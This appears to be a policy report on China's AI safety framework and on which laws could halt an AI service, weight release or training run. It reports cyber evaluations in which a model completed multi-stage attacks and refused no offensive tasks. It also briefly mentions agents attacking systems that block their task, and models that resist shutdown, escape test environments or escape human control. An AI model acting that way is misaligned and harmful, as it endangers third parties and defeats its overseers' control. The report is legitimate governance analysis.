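The grades don't specify who must act or how. TC260 calls for timely measures against risks to the public, national security and human survival, but that principle doesn't name an agency or a particular measure. According to OhmyNews, the Framework's content is supposed to pass into national standards, then into rules for each industry, and finally into companies' grading of their own systems. If this happens, the developer will often be the first to decide how dangerous its model is.

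### Cyber misuse, from description to countermeasure

Hacking is a practical example because the Framework describes the risk in detail and a leading Chinese model clearly poses it. TC260 warns that AI lets people carry out complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language, and that attackers could build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. Defenses that look for known patterns may fail against attacks that keep changing. An agent given a legitimate task may also attack a system that blocks the task, without being told to.

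Z.AI's GLM-5.3 matches much of this description. *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, describes an evaluation by the security research firm Irregular. In simulation, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. It refused none of the offensive tasks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, a model to which Anthropic restricts access.

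An official would apply the three factors to grade the risk. The model's ability is high, and the potential scale is very large because anyone can download the weights. The place of use is harder to determine, since a bank could use a general model to find its own weaknesses and a criminal could use the same model to break in. A cautious official could justify one of the top grades. Z.AI could answer that the grade should depend on each application, and that many applications are harmless.

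TC260 explains that a model's bad reasoning can turn into a real attack when behavioral limits, sandbox isolation and live monitoring are too weak. Z.AI can strengthen all three on its own servers but not on downloaded copies. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open-source model's safety mechanisms and that a developer cannot repair every copy.

Government oversight would come through inspections. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, quotes Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies as saying that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should review them and make spot checks. The Framework also depends on regular professional testing of safety guardrails and testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components.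 In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technical Support Center, one of the bodies that drafted the Framework, said this testing was still missing and urgently needed.

The chain for hacking therefore ends with the developer or the user. A month before version 3.0 came out, Z.AI announced that it was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and no published account attributes the delay to version 2.0. Reuters also mentions no action by a Chinese regulator after the later test results, although a private warning might not have become public.

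### How guidance becomes a duty

ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described version 3.0 of the Framework as setting out recommendations. In the television interview, Wen accepted that it was not mandatory but called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. He also thought that companies that followed it would gain their customers' trust. A regulator could therefore cite the Framework when criticizing a company, but would need a separate legal basis to issue an order.

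Standards can provide part of that basis. A Chinese national standard with the prefix GB alone is mandatory. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which a company may ignore unless a law, a contract or a regulator's practice makes it matter. GB/Z marks a guidance document, which carries less weight than a recommended standard. TC260's practice guides rank below all of these. A draft guide that TC260's secretariat published in January 2026 defines the series as standards-related technical documents that offer practical guidance.

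A voluntary text can become more important, as the standard for generative AI services did. TC260's February 2024 document on testing these services was not a national standard, but a national version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but the CAC relies on these tests when it reviews filings under the 2023 rules, so a company that ignores them risks not getting its service onto the list.

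This route also led to numerical thresholds. The 2024 document required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and required at least 90 percent of a sample of its answers to be acceptable. A tester can tell a company whether it has met these thresholds, but not whether it has met a Framework principle about keeping AI under human control.

However, these figures mainly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and other problems in what a chatbot writes. They set no limit on how well a model may hack or how often it may resist shutdown. The testing document also came out seven months before Framework 1.0, so the standard did not come from the Framework. The standard shows that a TC260 text can become a duty, but not that the Framework's warnings about loss of control will become one.

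In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, Outlook India reports, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by an agent, and users should keep the final decision. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard requires developers to prove that a person can always stop an agent, part of the Framework will have become law.

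### Emergency guidelines and the World Internet Conference proposal

On September 22, 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 published practice guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. AI Safety in China describes them as a method for classifying, grading and responding to security incidents. They do not explicitly address frontier risks. A company could use the guidelines when its service fails or is attacked, and a regulator could compare the company's response with them. The guidelines are only advice, so they give neither the company nor the regulator any legal power.

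They also apply to incidents. If CAICT found in a laboratory that an unreleased model could help make a biological weapon, nothing would yet have gone wrong outside the laboratory. The finding would probably not count as an incident unless someone first decided that a dangerous ability was itself an emergency.

A plan from the World Internet Conference, an annual event that China hosts in Wuzhen, comes closer to providing for a halt. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one of the conference's expert committees proposed a UN-centered framework for frontier AI that covers evaluation, early warning and emergency response. The possible responses include suspending experiments and halting deployment. Suspending an experiment could affect a model still in development, which a rule that applies only to products would not cover.

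No one can invoke the plan yet. The experts have no authority over governments or companies, and the United Nations has no body that can order a laboratory to stop. Governments would have to adopt the proposal and agree on who declares an emergency. Even then, a Chinese agency would have to enforce the decision against a Chinese developer under domestic law. Beijing risks little by proposing such a system while other countries have not agreed to it, so the plan is weak evidence of what officials would do at home.

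### Preview of binding rules or statement without force

There are good reasons to see the Framework as a preview of binding rules. The CAC guides the drafting, and its own technical center helped write the latest version. With the document on generative AI, a regulator had already relied on a TC260 text before it became a national standard. DigiChina's *Forum* also notes that Xi used the phrase "inherent and secondary risks", which matches the Framework's categories, in a speech on AI.

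Agents are the strongest evidence for this reading, but the three agencies issued their policy four months before version 3.0 gave agents their own category. The Framework may therefore record decisions that officials have already made elsewhere. It would still be a useful guide to Beijing's thinking, but a less reliable guide to the next rule.

The first reason to read the Framework as a statement without force is the CAC's caution. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, argues that after its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to issue new binding law and instead kept its influence through the yearly Framework. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but, in Concordia's assessment, creates no new duties for developers. A speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety,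 Huh?* thought that Beijing had put frontier risk on the agenda without making up its mind about it. By then, the loss-of-control scenario had been in the Framework for 20 months.

Framework 3.0 also contains plenty that a developer could cite in its own defense. It makes AI development the first priority and allows room for error through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. OhmyNews reports that the sandboxes include conditions under which a company is not liable. TC260 lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software among the inherent security risks of AI. An official who wanted to protect DeepSeek could argue from the same document that weakening a domestic developer would make China more dependent on foreign technology.

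Companies can make such arguments early because they help draft the rules. TC260's January 2026 guide on the safe use of AI lists Alibaba's cloud business and ByteDance's Volcano Engine among its drafters, alongside government testing centers. The companies' participation probably makes the rules more practical, since their engineers know things that officials do not. It also means they would probably know in advance about any threshold strict enough to stop their models, and resist it.

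The Framework seems to preview binding requirements for agents in commercial products, since a mandatory standard is already in preparation. So far, it mainly expresses concern about training runs and the release of weights. That would change if the agent standard, or a later one, limited a model's capabilities and required a test before its developer could publish it.

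## Legal powers to stop a service, a release or a training run

The Framework gives nobody the power to issue an order, so an official who wanted to halt a developer would need authority under a law or regulation. Chinese law clearly lets the CAC keep a public AI service from opening and lets several regulators suspend one that is already running. The main laws have no comparable rule on publishing a model's weights. Ethics rules from April 2026 cover research and development, but under them a committee inside the company usually decides whether to stop a project.

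### Filing before launch

A company must file a generative AI service that it offers to the public in mainland China if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Measures do not define the phrase, but a chatbot that discusses any subject with millions of people almost certainly qualifies.

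*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps before launch. The company first assembles documents showing that its training data complied with the rules, that it labeled the data properly and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass an assessment of the 31 security risks in the 2025 national standard, which concern content, fairness and reliability more than dangerous abilities.

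The CAC runs the filing and security assessment procedures, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a legal guide that covers events up to mid-2026. The Interim Measures do not divide the checks between the CAC's central and local offices. They set no deadline for a decision, list no grounds for refusal, and refer to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms for the formalities. This vagueness probably helps an official delay a launch. The official can ask for another document or round of tests, and the service stays closed without a formal refusal that the company could contest.

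Delay is less effective against a new model that replaces an older one in a chatbot already on the CAC's list. Article 17 mentions modifying a filing, but the Measures do not specify which changes to a model require a modification.

A company that opens a service without a required filing violates the Measures and may be ordered to correct the breach or suspend the service. In April 2026, the CAC began a national enforcement campaign whose targets included missing filings.

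### What the Interim Measures let a regulator order

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, which excludes most development work. A service that a Chinese company offered only to foreigners would also be exempt. The Measures do cover an API open to the Chinese public, because Article 22 includes services provided through programmable interfaces.

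Published weights are a harder case because they generate nothing until someone runs them, so a developer can argue that publishing them is not a service. Anyone who runs the weights as a public chatbot in China is providing a service and may have to file. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that presents exemptions for open source as a prominent part of China's regulatory framework. Developers would probably argue that open source is exempt if the CAC tried to apply the Measures to a release.

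Once a company offers a public service, regulators can learn a good deal about how it was built. Article 7 requires the company to use lawful data to train its models, including in the first and largest stage of training. Article 19 requires it to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. These articles cover the data and the workings of the service, but they do not let inspectors end a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be dangerous.

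Article 21 of the Measures lets regulators order a company to suspend a service. They must first apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend the service. Agencies other than the CAC can also act. Seven agencies issued the Measures, including the NDRC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, and Article 16 gives each a supervisory role within its own field.

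The regulator can act under Article 21 only if it finds a breach of the Measures. An evaluator's report could help prove a breach, but the regulator does not need such a report and does not have to act on it. The legal response depends heavily on the type of danger. If CAICT showed that a chatbot gave users working instructions for a weapon, the CAC could treat the answers as illegal content that endangers national security. Article 14 would then require the company to stop the output, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. The CAC would suspend the service only if the company refused or the CAC considered the case serious.

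A laboratory finding that a model resists shutdown is harder to fit into the rules, because the model has produced no illegal content. A regulator could perhaps rely on Article 4, which requires companies to take effective measures to make their services more reliable. The company could cite Article 3 in reply, under which the state is to supervise generative AI in a "tolerant and cautious" way.

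The Measures provide no appeal process of their own, so a company would presumably have to use the general procedures for challenging an administrative decision, which would take time while its service stayed offline. Legal 500 still describes the Measures as excluding research and development that the public cannot access, so the AI rules China has added since 2023 do not seem to have closed the main gap.

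### The Cybersecurity Law since January 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on January 1, 2026. It was the first revision since the law took effect in 2017, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a summary by the library's legal staff. A new Article 20 promises state support for AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, as well as stronger risk monitoring and security supervision. Legal 500 regards Article 20 as a statutory basis for later AI rules, but the article contains no power to stop a service, a release or a training run.

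The amendment also raised the maximum fine for a network operator whose failure to protect its systems has grave consequences, such as a large data leak, from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000). For operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, the maximum is 10 million yuan. Alibaba could easily pay any of these fines, so only the power to suspend or close a business would seriously threaten it.

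The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) lets regulators stop a service only for particular offenses. For example, they can close an app whose operator fails to check users' real identities. A company that fails to fix a security flaw in its product faces a correction order and a fine under Article 62, which does not mention suspension. If an evaluator reported a security flaw in a Qwen model and Alibaba ignored it, Article 62 would not let a regulator take the model offline.

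The law already requires a halt after a failed test for "key network equipment and specialized cybersecurity products". Under Article 25, these products must pass certification or testing before anyone sells or provides them. If a product fails, Article 63 requires the authorities to order the seller to stop, and in severe cases they can revoke its business license. The CAC and other departments set the list of covered products.

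This is the closest existing law comes to the sequence of test, threshold and order that a halt would need. A general-purpose language model is not obviously network equipment or a specialized security product, so the CAC would have to interpret the category broadly to include one. A model sold mainly for finding software flaws would fit better.

Evaluators face risks under the same law. Article 28 requires anyone who tests cybersecurity or publishes information about vulnerabilities to follow national rules. For serious violations, Article 65 allows regulators to suspend the tester's business or revoke its license. A private laboratory that broke these rules when publishing a flaw in a Chinese model could lose its license, while the developer that failed to repair the flaw might only pay a fine. This probably makes independent testers more cautious about publishing bad results, especially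 about a favored developer.

Three other articles could be useful to a regulator who wanted to act on a test:

- Article 58 lets provincial or higher authorities summon the head of a company when they find that its network poses a "relatively significant" security risk. The company must then make the changes they require. They do not have to wait for an incident, and a cluster of computers used for training is arguably a network.
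- Article 52 lets the CAC and other departments order a network operator to delete information that the law forbids anyone to publish. They could use it to remove weights from a Chinese website, but some other rule would first have to forbid their publication. New export controls might do this, but so far they exist only in draft.
- Article 29 forbids anyone to provide programs made specifically for breaking into networks. Under Article 66, the police can fine offenders and detain them for up to 15 days. A model trained only to attack computers might qualify, but a general model that also hacks well probably would not.

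Article 58 is the most promising of the three for halting training, because it applies to a risk and does not depend on a public service. However, it concerns network security, so an official could plausibly use it if a model were breaking out of its test environment but would find it much harder to use against a model that behaved normally and could explain how to make a pathogen. None of the three articles contains an appeal procedure.

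The amended law also covers any overseas conduct that harms China's cybersecurity, according to the Library of Congress, whereas the old version covered only harm to critical infrastructure. In grave cases, the authorities can freeze the assets of those responsible. Beijing could therefore punish a foreigner who used a downloaded Chinese model to attack Chinese networks.

### Cybersecurity review

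As written, the Cybersecurity Law uses security review to protect buyers. Article 37 requires operators of critical infrastructure to put a product or service they buy through a review if it may affect national security. The CAC organizes the review with other departments. If the product or service fails, Article 67 requires the operator to stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price.

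A review of this kind could keep a DeepSeek model out of power companies and banks, but it would not stop DeepSeek from training the model, publishing it or offering it to everyone else. The law gives the seller no right of appeal, and the authorities would fine a different party. The financial damage could still be considerable if large state customers left.

Chinese regulators have previously restricted AI software by limiting who could use it. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators quickly limited the use of OpenClaw in state-owned enterprises and government agencies in early 2026, citing data security. It is unclear whether they used Article 37, and ordinary instructions to state bodies would have been enough.

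The CAC has also used cybersecurity review more broadly than Article 37 suggests. Its review of Didi did not concern purchases by a critical infrastructure operator, such as a power company. An AI developer therefore could not safely assume that the CAC would limit reviews to procurement, although the measures against Didi affected only a public app.

### Whether emergency law already covers a dangerous model

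China's emergency powers are broader and less specific. Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities require network operators to take any necessary technical or other measures after an incident. Article 60 allows temporary limits on communications in a particular region, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Such an order could cut a data center off from the internet and stop any service it provided, but computers inside could keep training a model.

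For the most serious events, Article 59 refers to the Emergency Response Law. Zhang and colleagues explain that this law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The state has used the system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health crises. In February 2025, the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan that listed AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as dangers that need widespread monitoring and prevention.

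Emergency law could arguably be used against a dangerous model. China's leadership has already accepted that AI could cause an emergency, and the law starts with prevention, so officials should not have to wait for deaths before they act. If a test showed that an unreleased model could help someone start an epidemic, a government could treat its release as the event to prevent. Zhang and colleagues list suspending both public and internal access to a critically dangerous model as a possible emergency measure. Companies that supply computing power could also cut it off.

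However, Zhang and colleagues propose these as measures that China could adopt. They do not claim that the law already lets an official order them on the basis of a test. They define an AI catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and a bad test result is at most a warning of such an event. They describe the existing arrangements for reducing catastrophic risk during development as underdeveloped, and recommend duties for developers that the current rules lack.

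Emergency law would probably help leaders who had already decided to stop a model and needed a legal reason. It would be much less useful to a mid-level official with a worrying report from CAICT, who would first have to persuade a government that an emergency was approaching and would have little protection if the warning proved wrong. If an order were issued, the developer would have little opportunity to object before it took effect.

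### Ethics review of research and development

The regulators' powers generally do not extend to training. The clearest exception is the set of trial measures on AI ethics review that MIIT and nine other agencies issued on April 3, 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. The rules cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to public order, life and health, or several other interests, even if the project has no public users.

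Companies that do such work must set up an ethics committee. The head of a project applies to the committee with an emergency plan and a description of the algorithms, data sources, expected uses and risks. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It must consider whether people can control the system and intervene in its operation, which is close to what measures against loss of control are meant to ensure under the Framework.

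The committee reviews an approved project again, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or terminate it if the risks change, which would halt development. An applicant who disagrees with a decision on the application has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good, the committee must decide again within seven working days.

The committee's weakness is that it belongs to the developer. Under the rules, a company is supposed to let its committee work independently, but the company also funds it and appoints its members. A committee at DeepSeek that terminated the company's next flagship model would be acting against its own funder. Companies without a suitable committee must use an outside service center, which local authorities or ministries can establish and supervise, but a large developer can avoid this by having its own committee.

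For some projects, the state plays a larger part. MIIT and the science ministry keep a list of activities that need a second review by outside experts. It currently covers three kinds of development:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilize people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks.

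A private company's case goes to the provincial authorities, which organize a group of experts to review it. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. The second category of projects requiring expert review seems to include the model behind any popular chatbot. But under Article 26, a project may skip this review if it is already subject to a procedure such as the generative AI filing and that procedure includes ethical requirements. For the leading developers, the CAC's filing process, which focuses on content, could therefore replace the expert review.

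These rules are still the most convenient existing place to add a power to halt training. The two ministries can change the list without a new law, so they could add the development of models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities. They would also need to give the final decision to someone outside the company. Penalties for breaking the rules come from other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, and the ethics measures set no specific consequence for a company whose committee approves a project it should have stopped.

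### Which powers reach which kind of halt

The table compares the main powers. "Possibly" means that an official would have to interpret the text broadly.

| Power | Who decides, and on what finding | Public service | Release of weights | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | CAC, if a service has not met the requirements for launch | Yes, before launch | No | No |
| Interim Measures, Article 21 | CAC or another department, if a breach is serious or the company refuses to correct it | Yes | Probably not | No |
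| Cybersecurity Law, Article 52 | CAC or another department, if a law forbids publishing the information | Removal of content only | Possibly, on Chinese websites | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | Provincial or higher authorities, if a network poses a significant risk | Yes, through required changes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Cybersecurity review, Article 37 | CAC with other departments, if a purchase may affect national security | Only for critical infrastructure, though the Didi review went further | No | No |
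| Emergency law | Government authorities, if they find an emergency or a serious threat of one | Probably | Possibly, before publication | Possibly |
| Ethics review | The developer's committee or a service center, if the risks are unacceptable | Indirectly, through the project | Possibly, as part of the project | Yes |

A regulator can close a service under several powers, none of which requires an evaluator's help. The state has no clear power to prevent a developer from publishing open weights, but it can control how companies in China use them, because a public chatbot built on a published model needs its own filing. Training is harder to stop by direct order than a service or a release, even though the ethics rules, alone among these instruments, explicitly provide for ending a development project.

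A regulator can partly make up for these gaps with pressure. ByteDance could not easily refuse a private request to hold back a set of weights if the CAC could suspend Doubao the next week. This pressure works only if the company has a valuable service in China and the regulator knows about the model.

### Reliance on the developer to report

The law gives regulators few ways to find out about an unreleased model. Zhang Linghan pointed out in her interview with the Simon Institute that the law requires no regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers to report dangers. Zhang is close to the rulemaking. She led the drafting of one of the main expert proposals for an AI law, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* identifies her as the director of an institute of AI governance.

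The written duties to report are narrow. Under the Interim Measures, a company must report illegal content and illegal use of its service. The Cybersecurity Law also requires it to report security incidents, as well as defects and "other risks" in its network products. A broad reading of "other risks" might include a dangerous ability in a model that customers already use. None of these duties clearly covers a researcher who discovers the same ability in a model that has only been used inside the company.

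The ethics measures came out a few weeks after Ding summarized the interview, and they fill part of this gap. The head of a project must now promptly report changes in the project's ethical risks, but the report goes to the company's committee. The state receives an annual report on the committee's work and a progress report on each project on the expert review list. A developer could train and publish a model between reports to the state.

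Her account rests on a short summary, but the rules support it. They set no testing schedule for unreleased models and no deadline for reporting a dangerous result to the government. A developer could easily report such a result anyway, but if it feared losing its lead, it would have good legal arguments for waiting.

### Adding dangerous capabilities to the filing

Several commentators think China could close part of the gap without a new law. The speaker in *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, suggested that regulators worried about biological weapons could plausibly ask developers to cover that danger in the self-assessments they already submit. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argued in 2026 that Beijing could control the release of dangerous models with only a few additions to its 2023 rules. By comparison, an American executive order of June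 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal agencies.

Zhang and colleagues offer the most detailed version, which would add two conditions for approving a filing. The developer would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, perhaps using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations. It would also have to adopt a frontier safety policy, a document that commits it in advance to specific precautions if a model reaches a given level of danger. The policy would have to include thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the company plans its precautions before they are needed.

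TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI services is a precedent for this. It told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it did not require models to pass tests for these risks.

The proposal would connect a test result to a legal consequence, and the CAC already has the staff and the list to administer it. But it would have the same limits as the filing. A developer that failed the test could drop its plans for a Chinese chatbot and still publish the weights, unless the CAC also required filing for open releases. The test would also come after training, when any dangerous model would already exist on the company's computers.

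### Expert drafts of an AI law

A general AI law could set rules for services, releases and training runs. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 plans mentioned a draft law it was preparing for the legislature, but its 2025 plan referred only to advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI. AI Safety in China described this as an apparent step back, but also reported Zhang Linghan's argument that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. Legal 500 reports that the legislature kept AI in its 2025 and 2026 plans, and that the government had not published an official draft.

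Scholars have drafted AI laws of their own. One group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, has published several versions of a model law that includes a dedicated AI regulator and licenses for high-risk AI activities. Licensing would give officials a strong basis for a halt, because they could refuse or withdraw a license. It would also fit with the Interim Measures, since Article 23 already requires companies to obtain any permit required by law for a generative AI service.

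In early 2026, the group outlined ten changes for version 4.0 but did not release the full text. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, one change addresses "extreme safety risks" from foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. Developers would have to monitor and assess these risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against disasters caused by loss of control or by failures that spread between systems. Another change would extend the same duties to agents.

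The group around Zhang Linghan at China University of Political Science and Law published similar ideas at about the same time, calling for safety standards for frontier technology, early warning, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Some scholars now work with both groups, which makes a common position more likely. Neither outline, as the newsletter describes it, specifies who could stop a training run or what test result would justify doing so.

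Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly. They think China lacks adequate ways to assess open models or track their spread. They want a permanent center where industry, safety experts and regulators would assess models by their abilities and by how widely they could spread. The highest category would include capable models that would be a serious threat in the wrong hands. The center's main job would be to unify the methods and standards for assessing risk. The newsletter's account does not mention a power to block a release.

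## How a test result would reach someone able to act on it

The testers most likely to find a danger have no known direct channel to the officials who could stop a model. A warning from CAICT would normally go first to MIIT, the ministry that promotes the industry. The CAC, which can suspend a service, answers to a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and the two chains of command meet only near the top. A warning about serious cyberattacks would probably reach officials who could act eventually, because several powerful agencies worry about such attacks. It would more likely lead to a delayed release or tighter control of the weights than to an order to stop training.

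### The gap between expertise and authority

In July 2026, Asia Society's Center for China Analysis divided the work of governing frontier AI into five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorization. No institution in China or the United States performs all five. The people who understand a test result best therefore have to persuade someone in another organization, who may not be able to tell a serious result from a trivial one.

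The United States has built some connections between testers and security officials. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers in a top-secret environment. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. In China, Asia Society saw good relations between the testing bodies and the leading developers, but no sign that testers work as closely inside the companies as American testers do.

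The Shanghai AI Laboratory is technically strong, but its power over developers appears limited. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the lab can demand an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. A thorough evaluation also needs material that only the developer has, such as versions of the model saved during training.

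Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that Chinese authorities had started building a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. A better benchmark would give officials more results, but someone would still have to decide what to do about them.

Agencies with the power to act are probably best equipped to judge a test result about hacking. Asia Society credits both the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security with strong cyber expertise, and the army has its own. Their specialists could probably check a claim that a model can break into networks, even if they had never run a model evaluation. No agency with the power to act is publicly known to have similar skill in judging whether a model could help design a pathogen or escape human control.

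### Competing mandates

Each agency's main job affects how its officials would see a dangerous result. The last column below is an inference from those jobs.

| Body | Main work on AI | Likely view of a model that can carry out cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, data and algorithms | A security threat, but outside its usual work on what models write |
| MIIT | Industrial growth and technical standards | A product problem that the developer should fix |
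| NDRC | Planning, investment and computing infrastructure | A risk to a strategic industry, and a reason to guard the technology |
| Science ministry | Research funding and innovation | A subject for more research |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and the security of company networks | A tool for criminals |
| Ministry of State Security | Espionage and threats to the state | A threat in foreign hands and possibly a useful tool in its own |

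Some agencies both promote and restrain the industry. At a press conference in August 2026, MIIT's vice minister, Xin Guobin, announced that China had nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were organizing ethics reviews. Another MIIT official promised faster work on 6G mobile networks at the same event, according to 闫's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

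The NDRC has a similar double role. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a senior NDRC official, said the commission was speeding up legislation to supervise AI throughout a model's life. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but would also get transition periods and room to make mistakes. With a binding duty to disclose, a dangerous result could reach the government without going through CAICT or MIIT. Wang's remarks, as reported, do not specify who would receive the disclosures or whether they would cover unreleased models.

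Officials already discuss unreleased models with leading developers, but to protect them as national assets. In mid-2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including future ones. NDRC officials also attended, according to people who described the talks to Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times). An official who learned in such a meeting that a model was unusually good at hacking might conclude that China should keep it for itself.

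### Why it matters who CAICT and the CAC answer to

CAICT's parent ministry, MIIT, is supposed to help the companies that CAICT tests. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier who ranks above MIIT, manages the industrial base and state-owned assets, so a warning sent up this chain would pass through a series of officials responsible for industrial growth. They could weaken the warning without acting in bad faith. For example, an official who thought the developer could fix the problem in a month might see no reason to involve the CAC.

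The CAC's chain of command runs through the party. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Cai Qi holds positions in both the cyberspace commission and the Central National Security Commission. He is also Xi's chief of staff and the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body. If Zhuang took a warning seriously, he could therefore bring it to Cai as a security matter without first persuading the officials responsible for economic growth.

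The same connections tie AI regulation to information control. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control over content. Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought this was beginning to change, partly because Xi had spoken there about keeping AI safe. Both accounts depend on conversations at one event, and it remains unclear whether the CAC would treat a dangerous ability as its responsibility if the model had produced no forbidden content.

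MIIT and the CAC have the same formal rank, so neither can order the other to act. If they disagreed about a test result, they would have to reach a compromise or take the dispute to a higher leader.

### A hypothetical example: a model that can carry out cyberattacks

In a hypothetical case, a favored developer lets CAICT test an unreleased model because it wants a certificate for the launch. In a simulated company network, the model finds a flaw that nobody knew about, breaks in and takes over the backup systems without human help. It succeeds in four of ten attempts. The developer plans to publish the weights in three weeks. Only CAICT and the developer know the result.

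The developer could have prevented the finding by not registering for the test. Beijing has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, an approach Anthropic has advocated, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

CAICT's managers would then decide what to write. They could treat the test as a private service and give the result only to the developer. More likely, they would let the developer add filters, then retest the model and record the better score, even though anyone could run the published weights without the filters. The managers would also have honest doubts about the result, because a simulated network lacks the defenders of a real one. No binding threshold would settle the matter. Their strongest reason to tell MIIT would be fear of blame, because investigators would ask who had known if the model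 later broke into a power company.

At MIIT, a department head could stop the report by asking CAICT for more tests until the release date had passed. He could also soften it by calling the ability a security flaw and asking the developer for a repair plan, which would let the ministry keep control of the case and protect a company whose success reflects well on it. But MIIT also has cybersecurity duties, and its vulnerability database helped warn users about OpenClaw within weeks. A department head who took the finding seriously could send it to the CAC or up to Zhang Guoqing. If he chose Zhang, the CAC might not hear about it until the leadership asked for its opinion.

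The CAC could reply that the model was not yet a public service and had produced no illegal content. It could also ask the national computer emergency response team to repeat the test, which would make the result more credible but use up part of the three weeks. Its officials would have to consider the consequences for themselves of delaying a national champion over a false alarm. But after Wang Lihong's warning about models attacking real systems, the CAC would find it awkward to ignore a domestic example. The case would also let it extend its authority to unreleased models.

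MIIT or the CAC would probably consult the security ministries at this stage. Officials already worry that Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws that could be used against Chinese interests, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. They would immediately understand the risk from a Chinese model with similar abilities, but they might also want to use it. The army has teams that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. Security officials could therefore support keeping the weights secret while opposing any order to stop developing the model.

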